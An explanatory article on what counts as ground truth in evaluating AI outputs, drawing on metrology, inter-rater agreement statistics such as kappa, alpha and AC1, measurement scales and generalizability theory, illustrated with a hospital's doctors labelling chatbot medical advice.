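# Ground truth in evaluating AI outputs: what counts as a valid reference

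## What is a reference measurement, and what is meant by ground truth?

Ground truth is the common name for the answers, labels or values that an evaluator treats as correct when checking an AI system's output. A mathematics benchmark has an answer key, and a programming benchmark has tests that the generated code must pass. An evaluator may check a chatbot's medical advice against a doctor's verdict. Each of these is a reference, meaning a judgement or value against which someone compares an output. To call a reference "ground truth" is to claim that it is also correct. A benchmark score is no evidence for that claim, because a score of 92% means only that 92% of a model's answers matched the key.

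### Where the terms come from

"Ground truth" entered technical use through remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. A satellite image records how much light reached the sensor from each patch of land, but not whether the patch is maple wood or wheat. Researchers therefore visit some of the places in the image, note what grows there and match their notes to the pixels. In a 1972 report for NASA, R. M. Hoffer described such data about surface materials as essential, and researchers used them to calibrate the measurements made from above. Researchers use some of the sites to train the software that classifies the rest of the image, and others to test it. The tests reveal errors of omission, such as a stand of maples that the software missed, and errors of commission, such as a tree reported where none stands.

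A visit on the ground is itself a measurement. A hand-held GPS unit typically locates its user to within 6 to 10 metres, so the plot the surveyor visits may not be the land that the pixel in the image covers. Field notes had authority because a person standing in a wood can see the trees far better than a satellite can.

Machine learning engineers borrowed the term "ground truth" and use it more loosely. When they test a stereo camera's depth estimates against a calibrated laser rangefinder, their usage is still close to the original sense. But they also use the term for the labels that a spam filter learns from, even though people assign those labels and differ about what spam is.

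Medicine uses the term "gold standard", which is more modest than "ground truth". It means the best test available under reasonable conditions, and doctors know that it can be wrong. Some diseases can be confirmed only by autopsy, so the gold standard in practice is the best test that can be done on a living patient. Some epidemiologists call a gold standard "alloyed" as a reminder that it contains errors. The gold standard can also change, as it did when magnetic resonance imaging replaced an older X-ray method for diagnosing a tear in the wall of the aorta.

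### Measurand, true value and error

For example, a hospital collects 100 answers that an AI system gave to medical questions, and two doctors independently label each answer safe or unsafe. The hospital wants to use these labels as its reference, first to measure how often the system gives safe advice and later to test an AI judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person.

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, have precise terms for what could go wrong here. The standard source for these terms is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes on behalf of eight international organisations. The edition in general use is the third, JCGM (2012).

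The first of these words is *measurand*, which JCGM (entry 2.3) defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The third edition added the word "intended" because people sometimes measure something else. In JCGM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C, so the rod has expanded slightly and the physicist has to correct the measured length. The hospital has a worse form of the same problem. It wants to know whether a patient who followed the advice would come to harm, but it only learns whether the text looked safe to a doctor who read it. The physicist can calculate the correction from how steel expands, but the hospital has no formula for getting from a doctor's impression to a patient's outcome.

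JCGM defines a *true quantity value* (entry 2.11), or *true value*, as a value consistent with the definition of the quantity. It adds that this value is unknowable in practice, since the model behind a measurement may be incorrect or someone may have made a mistake. Metrologists differ on whether there is a single true value. In the older "error approach", there is one, and the aim is to get as close to it as possible. In the "uncertainty approach", a definition never contains enough detail to identify one value, so a set of values fits it. This vagueness creates a minimum uncertainty that, as JCGM notes, even the most refined measurement cannot get below. "Safe" is vague in this way. Advice to take ibuprofen for a headache is safe for most adults and unsafe for someone with a bleeding ulcer. Until the hospital specifies the patient, two careful doctors can give opposite labels without either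 making a mistake, and asking more doctors will not resolve the disagreement.

A *reference value* is a value used as the basis for comparison. JCGM allows it to be either a true value, which is unknown, or a conventional value, which is agreed on and known. JCGM's entry 2.16 defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. According to a note in that entry, the error is known when the reference is a conventional value and unknown when it is a true value. According to an annotation from 2014, the term can have either meaning but not both at once.

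People evaluating AI can easily confuse errors relative to a conventional reference with errors relative to the truth. If the AI judge disagrees with the doctors' labels on eight answers, it has made exactly eight errors relative to that conventional reference. The number of answers it got wrong about patients' safety is a separate count, which the hospital does not have.

### Uncertainty and traceability

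*Uncertainty* describes how well the measurer knows the value of the measurand, the quantity being measured. JCGM's entry 2.26, *measurement uncertainty*, defines it as a non-negative number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the information used. It may be a standard deviation or the half-width of an interval. It includes uncertainty in the measurement standards used, so an uncertain reference should increase the stated uncertainty of everything checked against it.

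Labels such as "safe" are categories, so they have no standard deviation. For categories, *Uncertainty*, an entry in the CEOS Earth-observation glossary, suggests using the omission and commission errors of remote sensing. In the hospital example, an omission error would be an unsafe answer that the doctors passed, and a commission error would be a safe answer that they flagged. Counting either kind of error requires a second, better reference.

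Metrology's official vocabulary is only now starting to cover labels. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which voting closed in July 2026, has a new chapter on "nominal properties", which sort things into classes without ordering them. It includes entries on reference values, uncertainty and traceability for such properties, and calls the activity "examination" to distinguish it from measurement. The concept of uncertainty is also under dispute. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), one working group wanted to redefine it as the doubt that remains about a measurand after measuring it. About 450 people gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two-thirds were in favour, but half said they needed more justification, and the drafters kept the old mathematical definition. According to the same minutes, metrologists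 at a workshop on AI in November 2025 concluded that their field and AI need a shared terminology.

Metrologists use *traceability* to explain why an instrument should be trusted. Under the JCGM's definition of *metrological traceability* (entry 2.41), a result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. A calibration is, roughly, a comparison with a standard whose value and uncertainty are already established. For example, the maker of a clinic's thermometer might have compared it with a laboratory thermometer, which a calibration laboratory had compared with a national standard that realises the definition of the unit.

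The doctors' labels have a loosely similar chain behind them. A doctor who marks an answer unsafe may be relying on a guideline based on clinical trials in which investigators counted injuries and deaths. But nobody has documented the links for these 100 answers or estimated how much uncertainty each link adds. Even a complete chain would not rule out mistakes or guarantee that the uncertainty is acceptably small, according to JCGM.

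### What may stand in for the true value

If nobody can know the true value, people who test measurement methods need a substitute. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines one, the "accepted reference value", in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023). It is a value that people have agreed to use for comparison, and it can come from any of four places:

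- scientific principles, which give a theoretical or established value;
- experimental work by a national or international organisation, which assigns or certifies a value;
- collaborative experimental work under a scientific or engineering group, which gives a consensus or certified value;
- the mean of a specified population of measurements, when none of the other three is available.

ISO expressly treats only the mean as a fallback and does not rank the other three by merit, though readers sometimes take the list for a ranking from best to worst.

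The standard covers results on a continuous scale, so it applies to labels only by analogy. The answer to an arithmetic problem resembles a theoretical value, and the maximum dose that a drug regulator has set on the basis of trials resembles a certified one. A specialist panel's vote on the 100 answers does not qualify as a consensus value, because ISO requires consensus to be based on experimental work. The panel's votes and the two doctors' judgements both belong with the fallback, as averages over a population of judgements, which has only two members in the doctors' case.

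ISO has also changed its definition of accuracy. The 1994 edition of the same standard defined it as the closeness of a test result to the accepted reference value. The current edition defines it as closeness to the true value, and notes that in practice the accepted reference value is used instead. A result that matches a faulty reference is therefore accurate under the 1994 definition but only appears accurate under the current one. The current definition is the better one for interpreting benchmark scores.

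### Reliability and validity

Suppose the two doctors agree that 70 of the 100 answers are safe and 20 are unsafe, but disagree on the other 10. Their 90% agreement suggests good *reliability*, the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. (Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and coefficients such as kappa discount it.) Reliability has more than one form. The hospital could test what ISO calls repeatability by having one doctor relabel the same answers shortly afterwards under the same conditions, and reproducibility by having a different doctor in a different hospital label them.

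Suppose that 15 of the 70 answers both doctors passed recommend a painkiller dose that an old guideline allowed but later trials found to damage the kidneys. Both doctors trained under the old guideline, so they would pass these answers again next month, and a third doctor of their generation probably would too. The labels are as reliable as before, but 15 of the 90 that the doctors agreed on are wrong. The problem is their *validity*, the degree to which evidence supports the intended reading of a result. The hospital reads "safe" as "will not harm the patient", and the trials are evidence against that reading for these 15 answers.

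The mistake then affects whatever the hospital checks against the labels. If the hospital uses the doctors' labels on the 90 agreed answers as the reference, an AI judge that copies the doctors' habits, including their use of the outdated guideline, matches all 90 and scores 100%. A judge that knows the newer trials and labels every answer correctly matches only 75 and scores 83%, so a hospital going by these scores would buy the worse judge.

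More raters of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because reliability statistics detect variation and the doctors did not vary. *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 textbook by Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo, makes the same point about automated graders. An AI judge may favour an answer because of where it appears in a comparison, and this position bias can be perfectly reliable, so reliability analysis can miss it. Validity does require some reliability, though. If the doctors had labelled by tossing coins, their labels would have carried no information about safety or anything else.

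Validity covers more than what ISO calls *trueness*, the closeness of the average result to the true value. A laboratory that tests a method for trueness has already decided which quantity it wants to measure, but in AI evaluation this is often undecided. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers cannot measure capability or risk directly and have to infer them from signs such as benchmark performance, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test items. He also finds that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory and has little metrology.

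### What the numbers on a scale mean

Many evaluators have raters score each answer from 1 to 5, rather than just label it "safe" or "unsafe", and then compare the average scores of two systems. Whether this comparison is meaningful depends on what the scores represent.

In the representational theory of measurement, numbers measure a property when relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things measured. For length, longer rods get larger numbers, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. Often only some relations among the numbers also hold among the things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives temperature as an example. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In 1946, the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers lose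 no information.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | membership of a class | any one-to-one substitution | safe / unsafe |
| Ordinal | order | any change that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals |
| Interval | order and size of differences | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius |
| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | multiplying by a positive number | length in metres |

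Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise. Raters mean that a 4 is better than a 3, but not necessarily that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2. Any other five increasing numbers would therefore record their opinions equally well, and the average can depend on which five the evaluator picks.

Suppose doctors rate ten answers from each of two systems. They rate all ten of system A's answers "acceptable", six of system B's "excellent", and the other four "dangerous".

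| Category | Usual number | Alternative number | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Poor | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Good | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent | 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| **Mean, usual numbers** | | | **3.0** | **3.4** |
| **Mean, alternative numbers** | | | **8.0** | **6.0** |

B wins with the usual numbers, but A wins by a wide margin with the alternative ones, even though the doctors' ratings are the same. The alternative numbers keep the categories in order and put most of the distance between them near the bottom of the scale, as a hospital might well want.

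The order of the two means can reverse because the gap between them is a weighted sum. Each step up the scale contributes the share of A's answers at or above that step, minus the same share for B, multiplied by the size of the step. At "poor" and at "acceptable" the difference in shares is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 in A's favour. At "good" and at "excellent" it is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. With steps of equal size the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.4, and B leads. With steps of 5, 3, 1 and 1 it is 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 2.0, and A leads. One system has the higher mean whatever the sizes of the steps only if its share is at least as large as the other's at every step and larger at one or more.

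Switching to a statistic that uses only the order of the ratings does not settle whether A or B is better either. B does better on the median, but A does better on the share of answers that are at least acceptable, and both results stay the same if the ratings are renumbered in the same order. Someone has to decide how bad a dangerous answer is compared with a mediocre one, because this cannot be derived from the ratings.

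### The question that remains

An evaluator checks an output against a reference, but the reference may need checking too. If the hospital comes to doubt its two doctors, it can ask five specialists to review the labels. The specialists' verdicts then become the reference for the doctors' verdicts, and they can be doubted in the same way. The hospital could check the specialists against published trials, but someone would have to judge which trials apply to which answer. The clinic's thermometer can be traced through a chain of calibrations to a unit that physicists have defined and know how to realise in a laboratory. There is no such unit for the safety of medical advice, or for most of what people now ask AI systems to do.

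## Does agreement between raters show that a label is right?

When nobody can trace a label back to a standard, evaluators usually have a second person label the same items and count how often the two match. The check is popular because it needs no reference, only two or more people to label each item. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They point out that a team can compare labels with the truth only where it already knows the truth, and that a team that knew it for every item would not need labels. After measuring agreement, many teams keep the majority label and treat it as correct.

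In interviews, several researchers said that high agreement does not make labels correct. They aimed for it anyway, because outsiders would not accept the labels without it. This pressure can change what a team measures. One team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and its coders could not agree whether to count an exchange full of interruptions once or three times. The team decided to give one label to a longer stretch of text, which it expected to raise agreement. As a result, the data no longer showed how often someone in court repeated a stereotype, although repetition affects listeners.

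### Four measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It does not correct for agreement by chance. Two raters who each pass 95% of items at random will agree on about 90% of the items.

*Cohen's kappa* allows for luck by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

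Expected agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their own rate of passes and fails but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the extreme case of two graders that pass everything. They agree 100% of the time, but expected agreement is also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

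*Krippendorff's alpha* equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. On an ordered scale, it can give larger disagreements more weight, so that ratings of 1 and 5 count as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

The *intraclass correlation* is used for numerical scores. One common version, described in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, models each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and leftover error. The coefficient is the share of the variance that comes from differences between items. Suppose one doctor scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a more generous colleague gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The "consistency" form of the coefficient ignores this constant gap and equals 1, while the "absolute agreement" form counts it and equals 0.77. A difference between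 the two forms is a sign of systematic bias between raters, according to *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019).

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) sets out which coefficient suits which design. The table follows his rules for the three coefficients he recommends.

| Measure | Raters | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | two, or an average over pairs | categories |
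| Cohen's kappa | the same two for every item | unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | any number, with gaps allowed | categories, ordered scales or numbers |
| Intraclass correlation | the same raters for every item | numbers |

Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa, when three or more raters sort items into unordered categories and each item has the same number of raters.

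### The prevalence effect

Suppose the hospital's two doctors mark 100 answers from a weak AI system and 100 from a strong one as "pass" or "fail". They agree on 90 answers in each batch.

| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors pass | 45 | 90 |
| Both doctors fail | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first doctor passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second doctor passes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
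| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **−0.05** |

With the weak system, each doctor passes half the answers, so expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. With the strong system, each doctor passes 95% of the answers. Expected agreement is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the doctors' actual agreement of 0.90, and kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. Krippendorff's alpha gives almost the same two results. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) used the strong system's numbers as a test case for comparing agreement measures.

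Raters can agree often and still have a low kappa. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and AI evaluators run into it regularly. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, raters scoring the form of summaries gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports low alphas despite moderate to high percent agreement for labels that mark errors in medical text.

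The low kappa for the strong system is still informative, because each doctor failed five answers and they never failed the same one. A hospital that wants to catch dangerous advice cannot tell from the 90% agreement figure that its doctors did not agree on a single example of it. Shankar and Bangdiwala recount that Cicchetti and Feinstein, who described the paradox in 1990, suggested reporting agreement on positive and negative labels separately. Here, agreement would be 95% on "pass" labels, since 180 of the 190 had a match, and 0% on "fail" labels, since none of the ten did.

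### The dispute over chance correction

Some statisticians think that kappa estimates chance agreement badly. Kilem Gwet objects that the estimate uses all the ratings, including those that raters did not make by chance, and that expected agreement should never exceed 0.5. His alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, AC1 sets expected agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters pass. This is largest when passes and fails are equally common and shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. AC1 for the strong system is 0.89. Another alternative, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), is twice the observed agreement minus 1, which gives 0.80 for both systems.

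Another oddity of kappa is that it can be higher when raters differ more in how strict they are, even if they agree equally often. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare pairs of raters who agree on 60 of 100 items. If both raters pass 60 items, kappa is 0.17. If one passes 60 and the other 30, kappa is 0.26.

To see why the choice between kappa and AC1 matters, suppose each doctor correctly labels 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe answers, and their mistakes are independent. Only the proportion of unsafe answers changes.

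| Unsafe answers in the batch | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of a doctor's "fail" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The doctors are equally skilled in every row, so the drop in kappa doesn't mean they got worse. Their labels, however, did get worse at picking out unsafe answers. When 1% of the answers are unsafe, most of the answers a doctor fails are safe, yet AC1 is still 0.89. Kappa is therefore the better warning for an evaluator looking for rare failures. AC1 more closely describes how often two raters will give the same label.

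Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, report that almost all experts consider percent agreement the most flawed index, but that they disagree about how its replacement should estimate chance agreement. Evaluators of AI judges also disagree about whether to use kappa when labels are lopsided. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its labels are lopsided. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chooses kappa because its authors expected lopsided labels and consider kappa robust to them. Publishing the four counts would let readers calculate any of these coefficients.

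A gap between raw agreement and kappa can come from computing them on different items rather than from chance correction. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 AI judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, which they attribute to chance correction. But their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. For the judge with the highest kappa, raw agreement was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511. If both came from the same items, the agreement expected by chance would have to be 0.69, but the paper describes the labels as balanced among three options, which would make it about 0.33. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from leaving out the ties.

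### Why 0.67 and 0.80 are conventions

Many papers grade kappa on a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. Krippendorff advises relying on data with an alpha of 0.800 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. Caban proposes 0.67 for exploratory tests of AI systems, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. A higher threshold is reasonable when mistakes do more harm, but no calculation leads to these particular numbers.

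No single cut-off can work everywhere, partly because of the prevalence effect. The equally skilled doctors in the calculation above reach 0.80 when half the answers are unsafe but fall below 0.67 when 5% are. Whether raters pass a cut-off also depends on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). A coefficient from a small sample is also imprecise. The kappa of 0.80 for the weak system has a standard error of about 0.06, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.92.

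### How reliability limits validity

Classical test theory, the standard statistical theory of psychological tests, explains why agreement matters at all. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a "true score" T and a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variance of X that comes from T. If E is unrelated both to T and to some other quantity Y, then

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability

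The correlation between a set of scores and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. If doctors' safety scores have a reliability of 0.49, their correlation with actual harm to patients is at most 0.70, however well the doctors understand safety. Averaging several raters' scores raises this limit because independent errors partly cancel. If one doctor's scores have a reliability of 0.50, the average of four such doctors' scores has a reliability of 0.80, and the limit rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

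Even a reliability of 1 is compatible with any correlation between X and Y, including zero. The name "true score" is misleading, because T is only the average score the same procedure would produce over many repetitions. A mistake that every doctor shares, like the outdated painkiller dose, is part of T and does not lower reliability.

The formula also assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the doctors who score the advice also judge whether patients came to harm, one mistake can affect both scores and push their correlation above the limit. The formula defines reliability as a share of variance, which the intraclass correlation estimates. Kappa and alpha don't always equal that share, so the square root of a kappa is only a rough guide to the limit.

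### How raters come to agree on wrong labels

Agreement is evidence of correctness to the extent that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose two doctors each label 90 of 100 answers correctly.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Agreed labels that are right | 98.8% | 91.7% |

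With shared mistakes the doctors agree more often, and the labels they agree on are less trustworthy. Agreement alone cannot tell an evaluator which column applies. Raters who trained together, read the same instructions or use the same shortcut are likely to belong on the right. (Whether agreement among AI models is any more independent is a question for the discussion of coherence.)

Outside evidence can help show whether the labels raters agree on are right. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two annotators labelled how scientific papers misreport the work they cite, and an expert then checked their labels. The expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels in one part of the data and 100% in the other. This suggests that agreement was informative here, although the samples contained only 15 and 49 citations.

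Norman and colleagues found that AI judges can be consistent but still biased by the order of the answers. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should have chosen the answer in first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Both almost always repeated their verdicts, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95, partly because the experiment's settings minimized randomness in the models' output.

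A simple rule can be even more consistent. Caban describes a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, and there is no second rater who might object.

### The case against kappa as a gatekeeper

In educational AI, researchers label tutoring sessions and student answers and then train models on the labels. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that teams in this field treat labels as ground truth once agreement between raters, measured by kappa, is high enough. A follow-up by Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), *Modernizing Ground Truth*, gives an example of what can go wrong. If coders define engagement as raising a hand, they will agree almost perfectly, but a model trained on their labels will miss the students who are quietly paying attention.

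A low kappa can also mislead. In a tutoring transcript from the 2026 paper, one coder marked an error when a student gave a wrong answer, and the other marked it five seconds later, when the tutor replied "Not quite". Both had noticed the same mistake, but a line-by-line comparison counts two disagreements.

Overreliance on kappa can be a problem only in studies that report it, and many studies report no measure of reliability. The 2026 paper cites a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5% of the articles had no reliability measures or coding protocols.

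The 2025 paper describes five alternatives or supplements:

- **Comparative judgement.** Raters say which of two student answers is better instead of scoring each one. In one experiment this raised alpha from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy by 13%.
- **Several labels per item.** In a study of toxic text, raters gave a strict label based on offensive words, a more lenient one, and one for how the remark would sound coming from a member of the group it mentions. Agreement did not always improve.
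- **Expert labels.** Two experts relabelled cases in which language models disagreed with the original label. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they discussed their differences.
- **Predictive validity.** Researchers compared scores for trainee tutors' written answers with the same people's multiple-choice results. The correlation was 0.42 for human graders and 0.48 for LearnLM, a language model.
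- **"Close-the-loop" validity.** Researchers test whether a system built on the labels improves learning. Students learned more when their tutors had advice from Tutor CoPilot, an AI system modelled on expert teaching.

The original objection still applies to some of these. The evidence for expert labels is a rise in agreement, and so is part of the evidence for comparative judgement. The experts' 0.851 also doesn't measure independent agreement, because they had just persuaded one another to agree. The 2026 paper criticises this practice when researchers do not explain how they resolved their differences.

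Prediction and learning outcomes are stronger evidence than agreement because they come from outside the group of raters, but they can mislead too. According to the 2026 paper, if a coder mistakes frustration for confusion, the labels may still predict poor performance, since the two often occur together. The Tutor CoPilot study did not connect particular teaching strategies with learning gains, so it supports the system as a whole more than any single label.

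In 2026 Thomas and colleagues reorganised their advice into four changes in practice: using disagreement to find unclear definitions, reporting who the raters were and how they settled disputes, auditing language models that act as raters, and collecting evidence of validity as well as agreement.

### A survey that tested its own raters

Caban's August 2026 paper examines the same problem in tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. He read 55 papers and recorded which agreement coefficient each one used and whether it suited the study's design. Three language models from different developers then coded the full text of all the papers without seeing his answers.

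The four raters reached an alpha of 0.834 on which coefficient a paper used, but 0.536 on whether the paper had used it validly, which is below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work. He judged that 80% of the papers used a mismatched or incomplete measure or none at all, but he does not treat that figure as settled and reports that the four raters' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. He also chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the percentage does not describe the field as a whole.

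The two alphas differ because a paper prints the name of its coefficient, but raters have to interpret whether that coefficient is suitable. Readers can also check a label for the coefficient's name against the printed text, without relying on agreement between raters. Such checks are worth making because 8 to 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers they were coding.

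Caban bases his argument on a simpler count, the 26 papers that report no chance-corrected statistic. But his breakdown lists five more that report only percent agreement, which is not corrected for chance either, so the count should apparently be 31.

### Agreement as a necessary check

These critics would all keep using agreement. Caban calls reliability a necessary condition for a valid score, Harvey and colleagues consider agreement useful as one indicator of reliability, and Thomas and colleagues want the usual coefficients reported with other evidence. The limit from classical test theory supports their position.

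A low agreement coefficient isn't enough reason to discard labels, because the sample may contain too few failures. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 outputs has only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Evaluators can deliberately include more defects if they reweight the results afterwards. Poor instructions can also cause low agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the raters' work and refusing to pay for it, although the more likely cause was an ambiguous or impossible task.

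Asking the same people to label the items again can help separate these causes. A rater who contradicts her earlier labels is probably guessing or careless. If two raters each repeat their own labels and still disagree, they may be applying different standards, in which case more careful work will not make them agree. Researchers rarely run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported it.

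## When competent raters disagree, is there one right answer?

The hospital's two doctors disagreed about 10 of the 100 answers they rated. Perhaps one of them was tired and misread a dose. Perhaps the question was unclear, because nobody had told them whether an answer counts as safe if it does no harm itself but fails to send a sick patient to a clinic. One doctor may be stricter than the other about everything. Or they may have different standards. One might think a chatbot should never name a dose, while the other thinks patients come to more harm when it refuses.

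Some disagreements between raters come from mistakes. A doctor who misread a dose will change the label when someone points out the error. There was one right answer in that case. Other disagreements come from different standards, and they can persist even after the doctors reread the answer, the instructions and the clinical trials. An evaluator who treats both kinds alike will either discard information about real disagreement or keep labels that are wrong.

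### Splitting ratings into parts

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as a form of measurement and divide the error in each label into three parts. The item part comes from whatever makes an item hard for everyone, such as ambiguous wording. The annotator part comes from a rater's stable habits, such as leniency. The residual is everything else, including lapses of attention. The approach builds on generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s to work out how much of the variation in test scores comes from the people tested and how much from the particular examiners, questions or occasions.

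In an invented example, three doctors score four answers for safety from 1 to 10.

| What the answer does | Dr Adler | Dr Bose | Dr Chen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests rest for a cold | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Names a painkiller dose | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gives no dose and refers the patient to a doctor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Suggests skipping a heart tablet | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | **7** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

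Each score is the sum of the overall average, the difference between the answer's average and the overall average, the difference between the doctor's average and the overall average, and a remainder. Adler's 8 for the painkiller answer is 6 + 0 + 1 + 1. The answer's average equals the overall average, Adler usually scores a point above average, and he gave this answer a point more than that. The remainders are zero except in the two middle rows, where Adler has +1 and −1 and Chen has −1 and +1.

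The variance of each part follows from these numbers:

- **Residual:** the squared remainders add up to 4. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives 0.67.
- **Answers:** the four row averages have a variance of 2.67. Subtracting 0.67 / 3, the amount that the remainders alone would produce, leaves 2.44.
- **Doctors:** the three column averages have a variance of 1.00. Subtracting 0.67 / 4 leaves 0.83.

Differences between answers therefore account for 62% of the total variance, differences between doctors for 21% and the residual for 17%. The 62% is also the reliability of one doctor's score, in the "absolute agreement" form of the intraclass correlation. Averaging the scores of n doctors divides the doctor and residual variances by n, so the average of three doctors' scores has a reliability of 2.44 / (2.44 + 1.50 / 3), or 83%.

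Some of the variance between answers may come from mistakes that all three doctors share rather than from real differences in safety. When Chew and colleagues apply their framework to real labels, they get around this problem by treating a consensus label as the true value and studying departures from it, which assumes that the consensus is right.

The split suggests where to spend effort. If errors cluster on certain items, Chew and colleagues recommend clarifying the instructions, piloting the ambiguous items and asking raters for their reasons. If errors cluster on certain raters, an evaluator can train or screen them, or recruit a wider range of people if the aim is to capture different perspectives. If most of the error is residual, it may help to shorten sessions, randomize the order of items and remove rushed responses.

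The residual can also contain differences in standards. Chen's low score for the painkiller answer could be a slip, or she could object to chatbots that name doses, and one round of scores is not enough to tell which. Chew and colleagues add a separate term to their model for such stable differences, but estimating it requires repeated ratings or something similar.

### What the split finds in real labels

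HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians judge whether an AI response to a medical conversation meets a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) applied generalizability theory to 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Differences in physicians' general leniency explained 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus inconsistency.

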